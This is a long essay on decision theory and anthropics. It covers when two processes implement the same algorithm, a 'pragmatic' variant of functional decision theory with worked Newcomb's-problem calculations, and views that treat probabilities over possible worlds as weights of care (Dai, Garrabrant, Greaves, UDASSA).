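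Bishop (2002) replies in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a finite period every open system still implements the trace of a program's run, which is the sequence of states the program actually goes through. This may matter for consciousness, which Chalmers and Putnam were arguing about, but it isn't a problem for FDT. An FDT agent needs to know what would be different if its procedure gave another output, and a rock that happens to match one run provides no information about that, so FDT would need Chalmers's requirement in any case.

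The calculators are a harder case, because the foreign one meets the requirement on both interpretations. It would respond correctly to any sum you typed in, whether "correctly" means adding or adding and then negating. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata at once and that our purposes may determine which description we use. He insists only that each description is objectively true or false. Shagrir argues that, on the available theories of implementation, one system can even implement different complex automata simultaneously. So when an FDT agent asks whether Omega ran the same algorithm, the objectively correct answer may be yes under one description and no under another.

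### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 an academic decision theorist proposed a variant called pragmatic FDT. Its agent looks for a relabelling that turns one algorithm into the other, rather than relying on a definition of when two algorithms are the same.

Let *f* be the function from one process's inputs to its outputs, and *g* the corresponding function for another process. A relabelling φ pairs the inputs of *f* with the inputs of *g*, and the outputs of *f* with the outputs of *g*, one to one. It is an isomorphism if

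*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x* that it covers. In other words, relabelling the input and then running *g* gives the same result as running *f* and then relabelling the output. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and flips the sign of the outputs. The ordinary calculator gives 7336, φ turns this into −7336, and the foreign calculator gives −7336. You don't need to know what a minus sign means in the foreign land.

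A label can stand for a set of physical events. Every way of entering 2 + 2 on a calculator counts as the same input, even pressing the keys by accident. The relabelling φ needn't cover every event. It can leave out a key that only one calculator has, or what happens when someone jumps on one of them. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma may have identical thoughts, but they only need to know that they will both cooperate or both defect.

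A pragmatic FDT agent decides in four steps:

1. Baseline: it works out which act CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from that act.
2. Search: it looks for isomorphisms that probably hold between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. Evaluate: for each candidate φ, it finds the rule from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, assuming that adopting a rule also sets the matching outputs of the other process. It allows for the possibility that φ doesn't hold, in which case the world behaves as the baseline calculation assumed.
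4. Adopt or default: if the best rule for some φ beats the baseline, φ is exploitable. The agent adopts the best rule it has found for any exploitable φ, and if there is none, it takes the baseline act.

An agent can exploit an isomorphism only if it understands the other process's inputs and outputs and knows how changes in them would affect what it wants. Nobody has suggested a usable isomorphism between a person's brain and the US economy, so the agent can leave the economy out of its calculation without proving that no isomorphism exists.

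However, the equation excludes very little by itself. In Newcomb's problem you receive one input and give one output, so your procedure matches anything with two possible states. If you pair the choice you are about to make with whichever side of a coin on the pavement is facing up, the equation holds. Putnam's argument about the rock uses the same kind of pairing on a larger scale. The coin is excluded only because φ must still hold whichever rule you adopt, and changing your mind wouldn't turn the coin over. What counts as a second instance therefore depends almost entirely on how the agent judges that an isomorphism is likely to hold.

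To decide what counts as a second instance of your procedure, the proposal relies on tests people already use. The easiest cases are an exact copy of the agent and a faithful simulation of it. Two machines running the same code also compute the same function, unless a timing difference or a hardware fault interferes. Different programs can do the same job, as bubble sort and quicksort both sort a list. Two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a very low offer, but that is enough if you only plan to make such an offer.

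If you can't see inside a process, you can try a wide range of inputs and look hard for one where its output differs from that of the process you are comparing it with. If somebody claims to be Omega, you can check her track record and run randomised trials to find out whether her predictions depend on people's decision processes or only on something correlated with them, such as a gene.

None of this requires a theory of what computation is. But the agent will often find no isomorphism, even when there is one, and fall back on CDT. The method can also fail, for instance against an Omega that rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option.

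### Newcomb's problem in four steps

Let *p* be the probability that your choice and the prediction are isomorphic, so that the predictor fills box B if you one-box and leaves it empty if you two-box. Let *q* be your causal credence that box B is full, which a CDT agent uses for both acts.

CDT recommends two-boxing, so the baseline is worth

*q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

If you one-box and the isomorphism holds, box B is certainly full. If the isomorphism doesn't hold, box B is full with probability *q*. One-boxing is therefore worth

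*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000.

Subtracting the baseline leaves *p*(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so one-boxing wins when *p*(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.001.

The proposal gives no numbers for Newcomb's problem. It recommends one-boxing when the predictor simulates you, because if you one-box, the simulation will have one-boxed too and the box will be full. With *p* = 1, the inequality also favors one-boxing as long as *q* is below 0.999. If *q* is 0.9995, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 but the baseline is worth $1,000,500. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because the simulation also took both.

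A value of *q* this high is plausible. If you know that the predictor never errs and you are nearly sure that you will one-box, you should be nearly sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent named Fiona in much the same position. She still one-boxes, because when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines that the predictor foresaw it and probably left the box empty. The pragmatic agent's baseline doesn't account for this, so it includes a million dollars that a two-boxer can't get if the isomorphism holds.

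The obvious repair is to evaluate two-boxing under the isomorphism as well. A two-boxer then finds the million only if the isomorphism fails and the box happens to be full, so two-boxing is worth

(1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One-boxing is now ahead by *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.001. The value of *q* no longer matters.

| Causal credence *q* that box B is full | *p* must exceed, with the baseline as proposed | *p* must exceed, with two-boxing also evaluated under the isomorphism |
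|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 1 (impossible) | 0.001 |

The agent already makes the repaired comparison in step 3, since two-boxing is one of the rules it considers there. The mistake comes in step 4, where the winning rule has to beat a baseline that ignores the isomorphism.

With a smaller prize, the mistake matters even when *q* is moderate. The 75%-accurate predictor from Cooper and colleagues simulates you only if its coin lands tails, so *p* is 0.5. If the prize is $2,500 and *q* is also 0.5, the pragmatic agent correctly values one-boxing at $1,875 but puts the baseline at $2,250. The repaired comparison gives the correct $1,625 for two-boxing. Without the repair, the agent takes both boxes and makes $250 less on average than it would by one-boxing.

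The four steps also don't specify whether the agent calculates its expected utilities before or after it observes anything, which is crucial in the counterfactual mugging. If it calculates after hearing "tails", paying costs $100 whether or not Omega's model matches it, so it keeps the money. If it uses the probabilities from before the toss, it pays whenever *p* is above 0.01, as a UDT agent would. Even an agent that is certain Omega's model matches it still needs a reason to defer to its less informed earlier self. The proposal doesn't settle this question, which it treats as an old dispute from game theory about whether to honour commitments that are no longer beneficial.

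### Whether the tests bring the old questions back

Bentham's Bulldog described two predictors that always agree, one that looks for a gene correlated with two-boxing and one that simulates you. A pragmatic FDT agent takes one box when the predictor is the simulator, but takes both when it is the gene reader and hopes to have the right gene. The agent rejects an isomorphism between its decision and its gene because it has no way to construct or check one. It would accept one only if it saw the gene change depending on what it decided.

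That demand is about what would happen if you chose differently, which sounds like the sort of fact pragmatic FDT was supposed to do without. Taken strictly, the demand would also exclude the simulator, since Omega ran the simulation yesterday and nobody has ever seen a past simulation change because of a later choice.

A randomised trial shows the practical difference between the simulator and the gene reader. Half of a group of volunteers, chosen at random, hear a lecture in favour of one-boxing before the predictors examine the whole group. If the lecture persuades people, the simulator will predict more one-boxing in that half, but the gene reader won't, because a lecture doesn't alter anyone's genes. You can run this trial without deciding whether the simulation and the volunteer are "really" carrying out the same algorithm. The tests do reintroduce facts about what would happen under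 other conditions, but these are the ordinary kind that a drug trial establishes, and CDT needs such facts too.

The trial also clarifies Bentham's Bulldog's complaint that your choice shouldn't depend on the method of prediction if the two methods always agree. If they would agree even in the trial, the simulator doesn't respond to the lecture either. Its predictions then don't follow people's decisions in the way that matters, and you should take both boxes from both predictors. If the methods agree now but would disagree in the trial, it is no longer strange to treat them differently.

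No trial can show that you should one-box. A CDT agent can accept the result and explain it by a common cause. On this account, the lecture changed how the volunteers think, and their way of thinking led to both the prediction and the choice. The CDT agent says your choice can't affect a prediction that has already been made. To one-box, you have to treat your present choice as settling what the simulation did yesterday. This is FDT's original claim, and testing the predictor doesn't make it more or less plausible. Pragmatic FDT answers the objection about sameness of algorithm but makes no progress in the dispute with CDT.

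The pragmatic view does somewhat better with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a physical process that affects both your choice and the contents of the box, and that gradually becomes more like an agent making predictions. At some point, FDT has to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could change the recommendation. On the pragmatic view, the switch happens where an exploitable isomorphism appears.

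This is easier to accept because *p* can rise smoothly as the process comes to resemble a predictor. With the repaired comparison, the two acts have the same expected utility at *p* = 0.001, where the recommendation switches, so the choice between them hardly matters near that point. Any theory that compares expected utilities has switches like this, and people accept them in ordinary decisions such as whether to take an umbrella.

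MacAskill also complains that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might rely on your past actions, or on your nationality if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She might also have painted the transparent box green because that is your favourite colour. None of these predictors runs anything like your algorithm. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases, and pragmatic FDT does so for the predictor who relies on nationality. MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

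This complaint is weaker in practice because you are rarely certain how a predictor works. With $1,000,000 in box B, you should two-box only if you are at least 99.9% sure that the prediction doesn't follow your decision. The proposal's claim that you will usually two-box against a perceptive person who relies on gut feeling therefore looks wrong at these stakes, since it is hard to be 99.9% sure that a good judge of character hasn't noticed how you make decisions. With a prize of only $2,000, as in Bentham's Bulldog's version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would require *p* to be above one half, and two-boxing against such a person would be much more reasonable.

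### A formal test for which computations are running

Pragmatic FDT leaves the search for isomorphisms to the agent's judgement. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to determine mathematically which computations the physical universe is running.

Their agent has hypotheses about both the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. It can be uncertain about a program's output because it hasn't computed it. Its beliefs are infra-Bayesian, which roughly means that it uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each policy by the worst of them. An operation called the bridge transform then turns a hypothesis into a statement of which facts about programs are physically manifest. The idea is that you may vary the programs' outputs in any way that preserves the information the physical world contains about them.

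In the simplest case there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the agent thinks a lamp will light with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.3, which is 0.2 for the lamp being on plus 0.1 for it being off. Within the overlap, the lamp behaves the same way whatever the program outputs, so the program may not be running. In the remaining 0.7, the lamp's behaviour depends on the output, and the program counts as running. The probability that the program isn't running is therefore at most 0.3.

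By this standard, the minus sign on the foreign calculator makes no difference, because you can learn the sum from −7336 just as well as from 7336. Putnam's rock presumably fails the standard. On any sensible hypothesis, the rock would be in the same state whatever the program's output was, and you could match its states to the program's only by running the program yourself.

But even in this theory, whether the universe is running a program depends on what the agent asking is uncertain about. If you already know what 2 + 2 is and ask whether the universe is running that calculation, the answer is always yes.

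Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform to let an agent locate itself in the universe by finding out which inputs its program is running on. They also use it to restrict updateless reasoning. They object that UDT makes an agent responsible for copies of itself that have false memories, and that an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. In their theory, an agent is responsible for its response to a history only if the universe has also run its program on every earlier part of that history. An Omega that simulated only your last few seconds and made up your earlier memories would apparently not meet this condition.

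The theory's main drawback arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that looking at the world in more detail might reveal small features that depend on further programs, and a closer look should only ever narrow your uncertainty.

Suppose an agent would prefer that some program not run. It can never rule out that the program is running, and because it plans for the worst case, it has to assume that the program runs whatever the agent does. The preference therefore can't affect any of its choices. The agent can be guided only by preferences on which running an additional program never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

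For a selfish agent, the principle implies that death is the worst possible outcome and that an extra copy of the agent is never bad. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent's loss depends only on its best-off copy, so adding a miserable one changes nothing. Similar conclusions hold for unselfish agents, except that the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can apparently imagine worlds worse than nothing.

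They offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. Perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Perhaps something is wrong with the formalism, although the simple repair they consider prevents the agent's uncertainty from shrinking properly as it learns more detail. Perhaps an agent can never be sure what follows death and gives some weight to an afterlife, which would make dying better than the worst possible outcome. The last option is to accept the principle and recommend it. You would then have to agree that a predictor who runs a simulation of you in agony makes things no worse than if she had done the calculation on scratch paper.

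## Replacing existence with caring weights

An agent that knows what depends on its choice still has to decide how much each branch counts. Dai's procedure uses weights for this. The calculation for the counterfactual mugging gave each branch a weight of 0.5 but left open what that number measures. Several writers propose that it measures how much you care about the branch. A caring weight is how much a world counts in your decisions, and it replaces any number for how real or probable that world is.

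### Four readings of a probability

Dai compares this proposal with three others in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). All four start with a list of possible worlds, each a complete history of how things might go, and give each world a weight.

| What is real | What a world's weight means | Dai's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| one world | how strongly you believe that it is the real one | it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
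| all worlds | how strongly you believe that you are in it | before observing anything, you have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| all worlds, to different degrees | how real it is | it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| all worlds | how much you care about it | it seems arbitrary which worlds you care about |

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds, so the total would be infinite if each weight were positive and zero if each were zero. Dai has two further doubts about the view that only one world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have been very lucky that the real one has life. We also know nothing about the process that picked the real world, so it's hard to see how we could assign probabilities to the worlds it might have picked.

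Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four readings. Your starting weights should represent total ignorance, but anyone who looked at them could extract some information. Dai doesn't think appealing to evolution solves this, because we can trust the weights our genes supply only if evolution worked roughly like updating on evidence, and then we have to ask what weights evolution started from.

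Dai leans towards the caring reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. For example, nobody has to prove that music is worth liking. But Dai admits that you could also see this reading as moving one more hard problem into the category of "values", where it may never be solved.

The caring reading also helps with the main objection to paying Omega. If 0.5 is your degree of belief that the coin landed heads, you should apparently lower it to 0 when you hear "tails", but it's less obvious that you should change it if it measures how much you care about the heads branch. A mother who cares equally about two children doesn't stop caring about one of them when she finds out which one she is visiting. You can therefore pay Omega because you still care about the heads branch, even though you know the coin landed tails, without relying on an earlier self who knew less.

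Anna, who refuses to pay, can still give the heads branch a weight of zero, but on the caring reading that weight is a preference, not a claim about what exists.

### Creatures that nobody simulates

Dai's caring reading still includes the claim that all possible worlds are real. Scott Garrabrant went further in a 2014 dialogue, *Preferences without Existence*. He accepts Tegmark's multiverse but thinks no part of it is more likely, or exists more, than any other. One of the two speakers, B, defends this view and ends up doubting that existence is a real thing at all.

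The other speaker, A, asks B about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. A pretends that if you start with a 2,791 by 2,791 square of live cells, creatures evolve and build a civilisation. One of them has worked out how to build a doomsday device, and others are trying to stop him. B hopes they succeed.

A then says that nobody will ever learn the result, then that the simulation has been cancelled, and later that it never ran. B keeps hoping, because the hope was about what follows from the rule, whether or not a computer runs it. But B cares much less about the creatures when A says that their world really runs on a rule that takes millions of bits to describe. B thinks simple things are more important and more beautiful, and calls this a personal preference.

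A replies that preferences like these are negligible compared with preferences about things that really exist. B can't make much sense of that. B puts more effort into improving our world than into improving the Game of Life, but only because our world is much easier to change.

This view doesn't change ordinary uses of "exists". When a commenter asked about the sentence "Paris exists but Minas Tirith doesn't" (Minas Tirith is a city in Tolkien), Garrabrant answered that "exists" here means being somewhere in the visible universe, which makes the sentence true. Carnap would have called whether Paris exists in this sense an internal question. Garrabrant rejects only the idea that "exists" has a further meaning that applies to whole universes.

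You can make B's preference for simplicity precise by choosing a programming language and finding the shortest program that computes a world's whole history. If that program is *L* bits long, the world gets a weight of 2^−*L*. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a world that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses weights like these as probabilities. B uses them as degrees of care and says this changes none of the decisions.

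These weights fall steeply as rules get more complicated. If the complicated rule takes a million more bits to specify than the Game of Life, its creatures count less by a factor with more than 300,000 digits. B says only that the hope for them is "not nearly as much".

### Why choices can't separate belief from care

Suppose act A yields 10 units of utility in world 1 and nothing in world 2, and act B yields 30 units in world 2 and nothing in world 1. One agent thinks world 1 has a probability of 0.8. Another gives the two worlds equal weight but multiplies all utilities in world 1 by 1.6 and those in world 2 by 0.4.

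| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2, original utilities | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Weights 0.5 and 0.5, rescaled utilities | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |

Both agents choose A. They will also agree about every other choice between acts with results in these two worlds, because only the product of weight and utility enters the sum. You could also use weights of 0.1 and 0.9, as long as you multiplied the utilities by 8 and 2/9.

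Economists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. The statistician L. J. Savage proved that if your choices satisfy certain axioms, they determine a probability for every event. Offered the same prize on either of two events, you should pick the one you think is more likely. But this works only if the prize is worth the same to you whichever event happens. Suppose Dora would rather receive $10,000 if her house burns down than if it doesn't. She may think a fire is more likely than not, or she may need the money more after one.

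In everyday life, we can ask Dora or look up how many houses burn down each year. It is often important to do this. For example, many people think that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's preferences. But nobody can look up how often a possible world turns out to be real. (The problem arises for agents that maximise expected utility. If an agent is especially cautious about unknown odds, its choices can sometimes reveal its probabilities and utilities separately.)

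*Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (Demski, 2018) describes a more drastic way of mixing the two, which builds on work by Garrabrant, Nesov, Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Suppose you are equally likely to be in Left World or Right World, and equally likely to take the left path or the right one. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Going left has an expected value of 0.25, and going right has an expected value of −0.25.

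We can plot each combination of world and path as a point, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability multiplied by its utility on the vertical axis. If we rotate all the points by 30 degrees and read off new probabilities and utilities, going left is still better. An agent with these new probabilities and utilities would therefore make the same choice as you, but its beliefs would be strange. Its choice of path would be evidence about which world it is in, and the probability of Left World given that it goes left would be about 25% instead of 50%.

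Demski thinks this makes it more natural to see probabilities as a measure of care than as estimates of some objective "magical reality fluid". A commenter points out that traders do something similar when they price assets. They use "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine how likely an event is with how much people would value money if it happened.

Another commenter asks why we should think this is more than a mathematical trick. A third prefers to define probabilities first, using conditions for coherent beliefs, and to introduce utilities later. This seems a fair reply. If two accounts of an agent predict the same choices, we can't tell from its choices which account is right. But the accounts could still differ, unless beliefs are just dispositions to choose.

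Even people who accept the caring view usually keep the weights separate from the utilities. Matolcsi (2026) proposes a version of this view, called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. One reply in the discussion below it puts caring about happy experiences in the utility function and caring about simple worlds in the weights.

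### Caring about the branches of a quantum measurement

*Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) used caring weights to solve a problem in physics. Suppose Alice measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, and quantum mechanics gives spin-down a probability of 0.6. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, each in its own branch, so it's unclear what the 0.6 is a probability of.

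Some philosophers answer that Alice should be uncertain which of her two successors she will become, but Greaves disagrees. Each successor is related to Alice as any person is related to her recent past self, and no further fact determines which one is really her. Alice will see spin-up and she will also see spin-down, though neither successor will see both. She already knows this, so she has nothing left to be uncertain about.

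Greaves suggests that Alice should care about each successor in proportion to the weight that quantum mechanics gives its branch. Suppose someone asks her to sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her spin-down successor will get chocolate and her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither will get anything. If the spin-down branch has weight 0.6 and the spin-up branch 0.4, and chocolate is worth 1 and olives −1, signing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Alice should sign because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

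There is no definite number of branches, so caring equally about every branch is not well defined, even if it may seem fairer. Physicists can divide the world into branches more or less finely, and a slightly different division can greatly change how many contain spin-up without changing their total weight.

Many-worlds also seems hard to test, since every possible result happens in some branch. Greaves replies that caring weights determine how you should bet. If your weight for the spin-down branch is 0.6, you should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on spin-down. If you bet this way but use a nonstandard rule to revise your confidence in quantum mechanics after seeing the result, someone could offer you a series of bets that you would accept and that would lose you money in every branch. Caring weights can therefore replace probabilities when scientists test a theory.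 Greaves admits that the argument doesn't work against someone who insists that the result has no bearing on the theory and never revises their confidence.

In Greaves's view, all the branches are equally real, even those with low weight, so the weights don't replace existence. They also come from physics, whereas B's come from a taste for simplicity.

This version gives you no reason to pay Omega, even if the coin is quantum. The weights apply to your own successors, and once you have heard "tails", you have no successors in the heads branch. To justify paying, you need to care about worlds you can't reach from where you are now, as Garrabrant does.

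### Whether anticipation is only preparation

In Garrabrant's dialogue, A complains that B doesn't *expect* to observe simple things. B replies that they care more about what they do in cases where they observe simple things, so they prepare for those cases, and asks how that differs from anticipation. A feels there is a difference but can't say what it is.

One possible difference shows up when preparation is impossible. Someone waiting for a test result may have nothing left to do, but she can still expect good news and be shocked when it's bad. B could answer that dread and surprise evolved because they usually help us prepare, and that we still feel them when they don't. This may well explain why we have the feelings. But she also seems to wonder what will happen to her, and she would probably not accept an account of what she cares about as an answer.

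A commenter asked Garrabrant, in effect, why people don't win at casinos by caring very hard about winning. Another commenter explained that caring very hard about winning means giving it a high utility, whereas B's view is about caring what happens in some worlds and not in others. The right comparison is therefore someone who doesn't care what happens in any world where she loses. She would happily bet her house on one spin of the roulette wheel. She would nearly always end up homeless, in the ordinary sense of "nearly always", but only in worlds she doesn't care about.

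Dai faced a similar objection. If there is no fact about which world is real, why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, with all the weight on worlds where everything goes your way? Dai answered that you don't have such a prior, because you also care about the other worlds and want to make them better. You don't adopt one for the same reason you don't change your utility function to give everything infinite utility. The objector said they had tried wishful thinking when they were younger, and it had failed. But on the caring view, past failures are a reason to expect more failures only if you already give more weight to worlds where the future resembles the past.

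So the caring view doesn't justify wishful thinking for people with ordinary cares, but it gives no grounds for objecting to someone whose cares are different. The commenter kokotajlod illustrates this with a person who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. If the universe is big enough, infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems with such a teapot. The person can say they care about those copies, and go on acting as if the teapot is there.

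Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between this person's position and B's, and compared the question to morality. Garrabrant thinks that killing really is bad and that simple worlds really are more important, and wouldn't expect a change of mind to make either claim false.

kokotajlod was not satisfied, and imagined a society that disagrees about which measure of simplicity to use, so that its members expect different results from a big physics experiment. On the caring view, this is an ethical disagreement, and the experiment can't settle it. People on the losing side can say that they must live in a more complicated world than they had hoped, and that they never predicted anything. They would still bet differently from then on, as anyone would after updating. But they would have lost the ability to say that they had been wrong, which seems a high price to pay for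 avoiding claims about existence.

Greaves's version avoids this problem because the weights belong to the physical theory. If a theory gives low weight to the branches with the result you see, you can count that against the theory.

### Why the world looks orderly

If every mathematically possible experience occurs, then somebody with exactly your memories is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky. Benya Fallenstein (2014) gives this example in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* and asks why you don't remember seeing anything so disorderly. One answer is that orderly experiences must also occur, and yours happen to be among them.

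A asks B whether it isn't very unlikely that we would find ourselves in a simple world. B admits that this part of the view is a little fuzzy, but replies that the question makes no sense, because calling something unlikely requires a measure of how likely the different worlds are, and B doesn't think there is one.

That reply is consistent, but it leaves B unable to explain why the world is orderly. Someone who thinks that simple worlds are more probable, or more real, can say that we should expect order. B can only say that they care more about orderly worlds, which doesn't explain why they observe one. A commenter on Fallenstein's post similarly argues that most complicated worlds don't look simple, so a theory that leads us to expect a simple-looking world has an enormous advantage.

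Fallenstein points out another unsettling consequence. Even if physicists discovered a very simple theory that agreed with every experiment, you wouldn't know that your world was simple. Perhaps somebody once interfered with evolution so that orchids would exist, whereas the laws of physics alone would have produced a world with no orchids and slightly different people. Complicated worlds that contain someone with your experiences far outnumber simple ones, so yours is probably complicated. You should still act as if it's simple, because that gives the best results in the worlds you care about most. Fallenstein doesn't consider this a good argument against the view.

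Some people would care about existence if there turned out to be such a thing. Fallenstein thinks that a multiverse without degrees of reality is the most likely hypothesis, but is not extremely confident in it. If existence does matter, then the difference between living through tomorrow and being hit by a car today is huge. Fallenstein therefore suggests acting as if existence matters until something obviously disorderly happens. For example, everybody on Earth might hear a voice announce that they live in a multiverse without a measure. (A commenter noted that you would have just as much reason to believe this if the voice announced the opposite.)

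You lose little by following the plan if you care almost as much about a simple world with one strange event as about a perfectly simple one. Fallenstein does, and so rejects weights that fall as steeply as 2^−*L*. The plan also relies on an ordinary probability, rather than a caring weight, for whether existence matters. Garrabrant allows some ordinary probabilities, for logical facts you haven't worked out.

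### Where such cares could have come from

cousin_it asked Garrabrant whether evolution has given us a measure of care over all possible worlds. If so, which of our ancestors already had it? Did monkeys, fish or bacteria?

Garrabrant answered that even bacteria have something of the sort, since the way they work depends on chemistry not changing. cousin_it objected that bacteria have adapted to their own environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones. Evolution has had billions of years to build in information about this world, and an animal would be less efficient if it had to start again from weights over every world.

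Garrabrant replied that caring about worlds that don't contain you has no effect on what you do, so evolution doesn't select against it. This explains how such caring could survive, but not how it arose. It also doesn't apply to someone facing a predictor, because caring about other worlds can then lose them money. Anyone who pays Omega in the tails branch is $100 poorer there, so natural selection in that branch would favour people who keep their money.

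It is easier to explain why animals *expect* regularity. Nesov, commenting on Fallenstein's post, suggests that evolution killed off "anti-inductive" creatures, meaning those that expected something to happen because it never had before. But this assumes a world in which such expectations fail. Nesov admits relying on a preference for simplicity to choose this explanation over one in which magic produced the same minds in a weird world.

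Greaves gives a similar explanation for why people care about branches according to their quantum weight. People who didn't care in this way have mostly left no successors in the high-weight branches. But this wouldn't trouble someone who doesn't care about weight, since they don't mind dying out in those branches. Greaves thinks the same is true of ordinary self-interest. Evolution explains why people care about their own futures, but it doesn't prove that someone who doesn't care ought to.

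### Whether the weights are unfair

If simpler worlds count for more, people in worlds with complicated laws of physics count for less than people in worlds with simple ones. Garrabrant's critics called this "physics racism". One argued that a monkey doesn't know the fundamental laws and wouldn't care if they were uglier, so it makes little sense to care less about people because of their physics. kokotajlod thought that people in complicated worlds might be less beautiful in some abstract way but were no less valuable, and that you should help them if you can.

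Garrabrant first replies that the comparison is between two infinite collections of worlds. You could match each simple world with a million complicated ones, or each complicated world with a million simple ones, so there is no fact about which collection is bigger. To say that the weights are unfair, you need another measure to judge them by, and Garrabrant doesn't think there is a correct one.

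This works for whole collections but not for individual worlds. In Dai's decision procedure, each program has its own weight. Suppose a predictor offers to help either one person in a simple world or a million people in a world that takes 20 more bits to specify. The simple world's weight is 1,048,576 times larger, so under this procedure you should help the one person. Garrabrant says the weights aren't meant to rank one person above a million others, but they do in this case.

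Dai offers a better defence, which begins with an attempt to care about everyone equally. Suppose a computer reads its program from an infinitely long tape of 0s and 1s. You give half of your care to the tapes that begin with 0 and half to those that begin with 1. You then divide each half equally according to the second bit, and so on, so that you never favour one tape over another.

A computer running a short program reads only the beginning of its tape. If a world's program is 3 bits long, one tape in eight begins with it, and all of those tapes compute the same world. If the program is 23 bits long, only about one tape in 8.4 million begins with it. The simple world gets about a million times as much care because about a million times as many tapes compute it, not because you value its people more. Dai thinks some people will find this easier to accept than saying that some worlds are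 more real or that some people matter less.

Garrabrant agrees with the construction but wouldn't say that there are "more copies" of the simple world, because the only measure of how many copies there are is the one you choose. Dividing equally among tapes is not the same as dividing equally among people. The extra tapes for the simple world differ only in bits that the computer never reads, and someone in the complicated world could reasonably ask why those bits should count in anyone's favour. Garrabrant acknowledges the intuition that a million identical runs of one good world are worth less than a million different good worlds, but suspects that it comes from our experience of diminishing returns within a single world.

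## Choosing the weights

Dai's tapes give a weight to each world, but that isn't always enough to compare two acts, because a short program can compute an enormous world. Suppose that for every number *n* there is a world whose program is *n* bits long and that contains more than 2^*n* planets. Each of these worlds adds at least one planet to the weighted total, so the total is infinite. If you carry an umbrella, you will help infinitely many versions of yourself and inconvenience infinitely many others, so you can't use the sum to decide whether to carry it. To get a finite answer, you have to either divide each world's weight among the moments inside it or limit how much value a world can contribute.

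### Weighting moments by the programs that locate them

The best-known formal proposal, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), divides the weight among moments. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed it on a mailing list and later gave it up in favour of UDT.

Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, assumes that only patterns of information exist. These include numbers, universes and observer-moments, which are stretches of someone's experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The universal distribution weights all these patterns as Dai's tapes weight worlds, so a pattern gets roughly 2^−*L* if the shortest program that prints it is *L* bits long. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should then think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments according to these weights.

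Finney suspects that the programs that contribute most to the weight of a human experience have two parts. The first computes a universe, and the second finds the observer in it. If the first part takes 1,000 bits and the second takes 300, the experience gets a weight of about 2^−1300. A program that listed every detail of the experience directly would probably be much longer, so it would contribute much less weight.

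Finney treats the weights as probabilities, and admits that this seems to imply you might be a table or the number 3. If you treat them as caring weights instead, you have to care more about people who are easier to locate. Suppose a million identical people are in numbered rooms, and the shortest locator for each person ends with the room number in binary. The number 1 takes one digit and 1,000,000 takes twenty, so the person in room 1 counts about 500,000 times as much as the person in the last room. Garrabrant can say that simple laws of physics are beautiful, but it's hard to say anything similar about low room numbers. One advantage is that the weights still have a finite sum if there are infinitely many rooms.

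### Which computer, and which worlds

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. UDASSA allows any universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other given the right program. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the first post of a 2026 series, David Matolcsi points out that one of these machines has Bigfoot built into its programming language. On that machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program.

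The usual reply is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. If it takes 100 bits of instructions to make your machine imitate mine, your weight for a pattern can be lower than mine by a factor of at most about 2^100, and enough evidence will make up for that. Matolcsi answers that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and wants to know whether to go into the next room.

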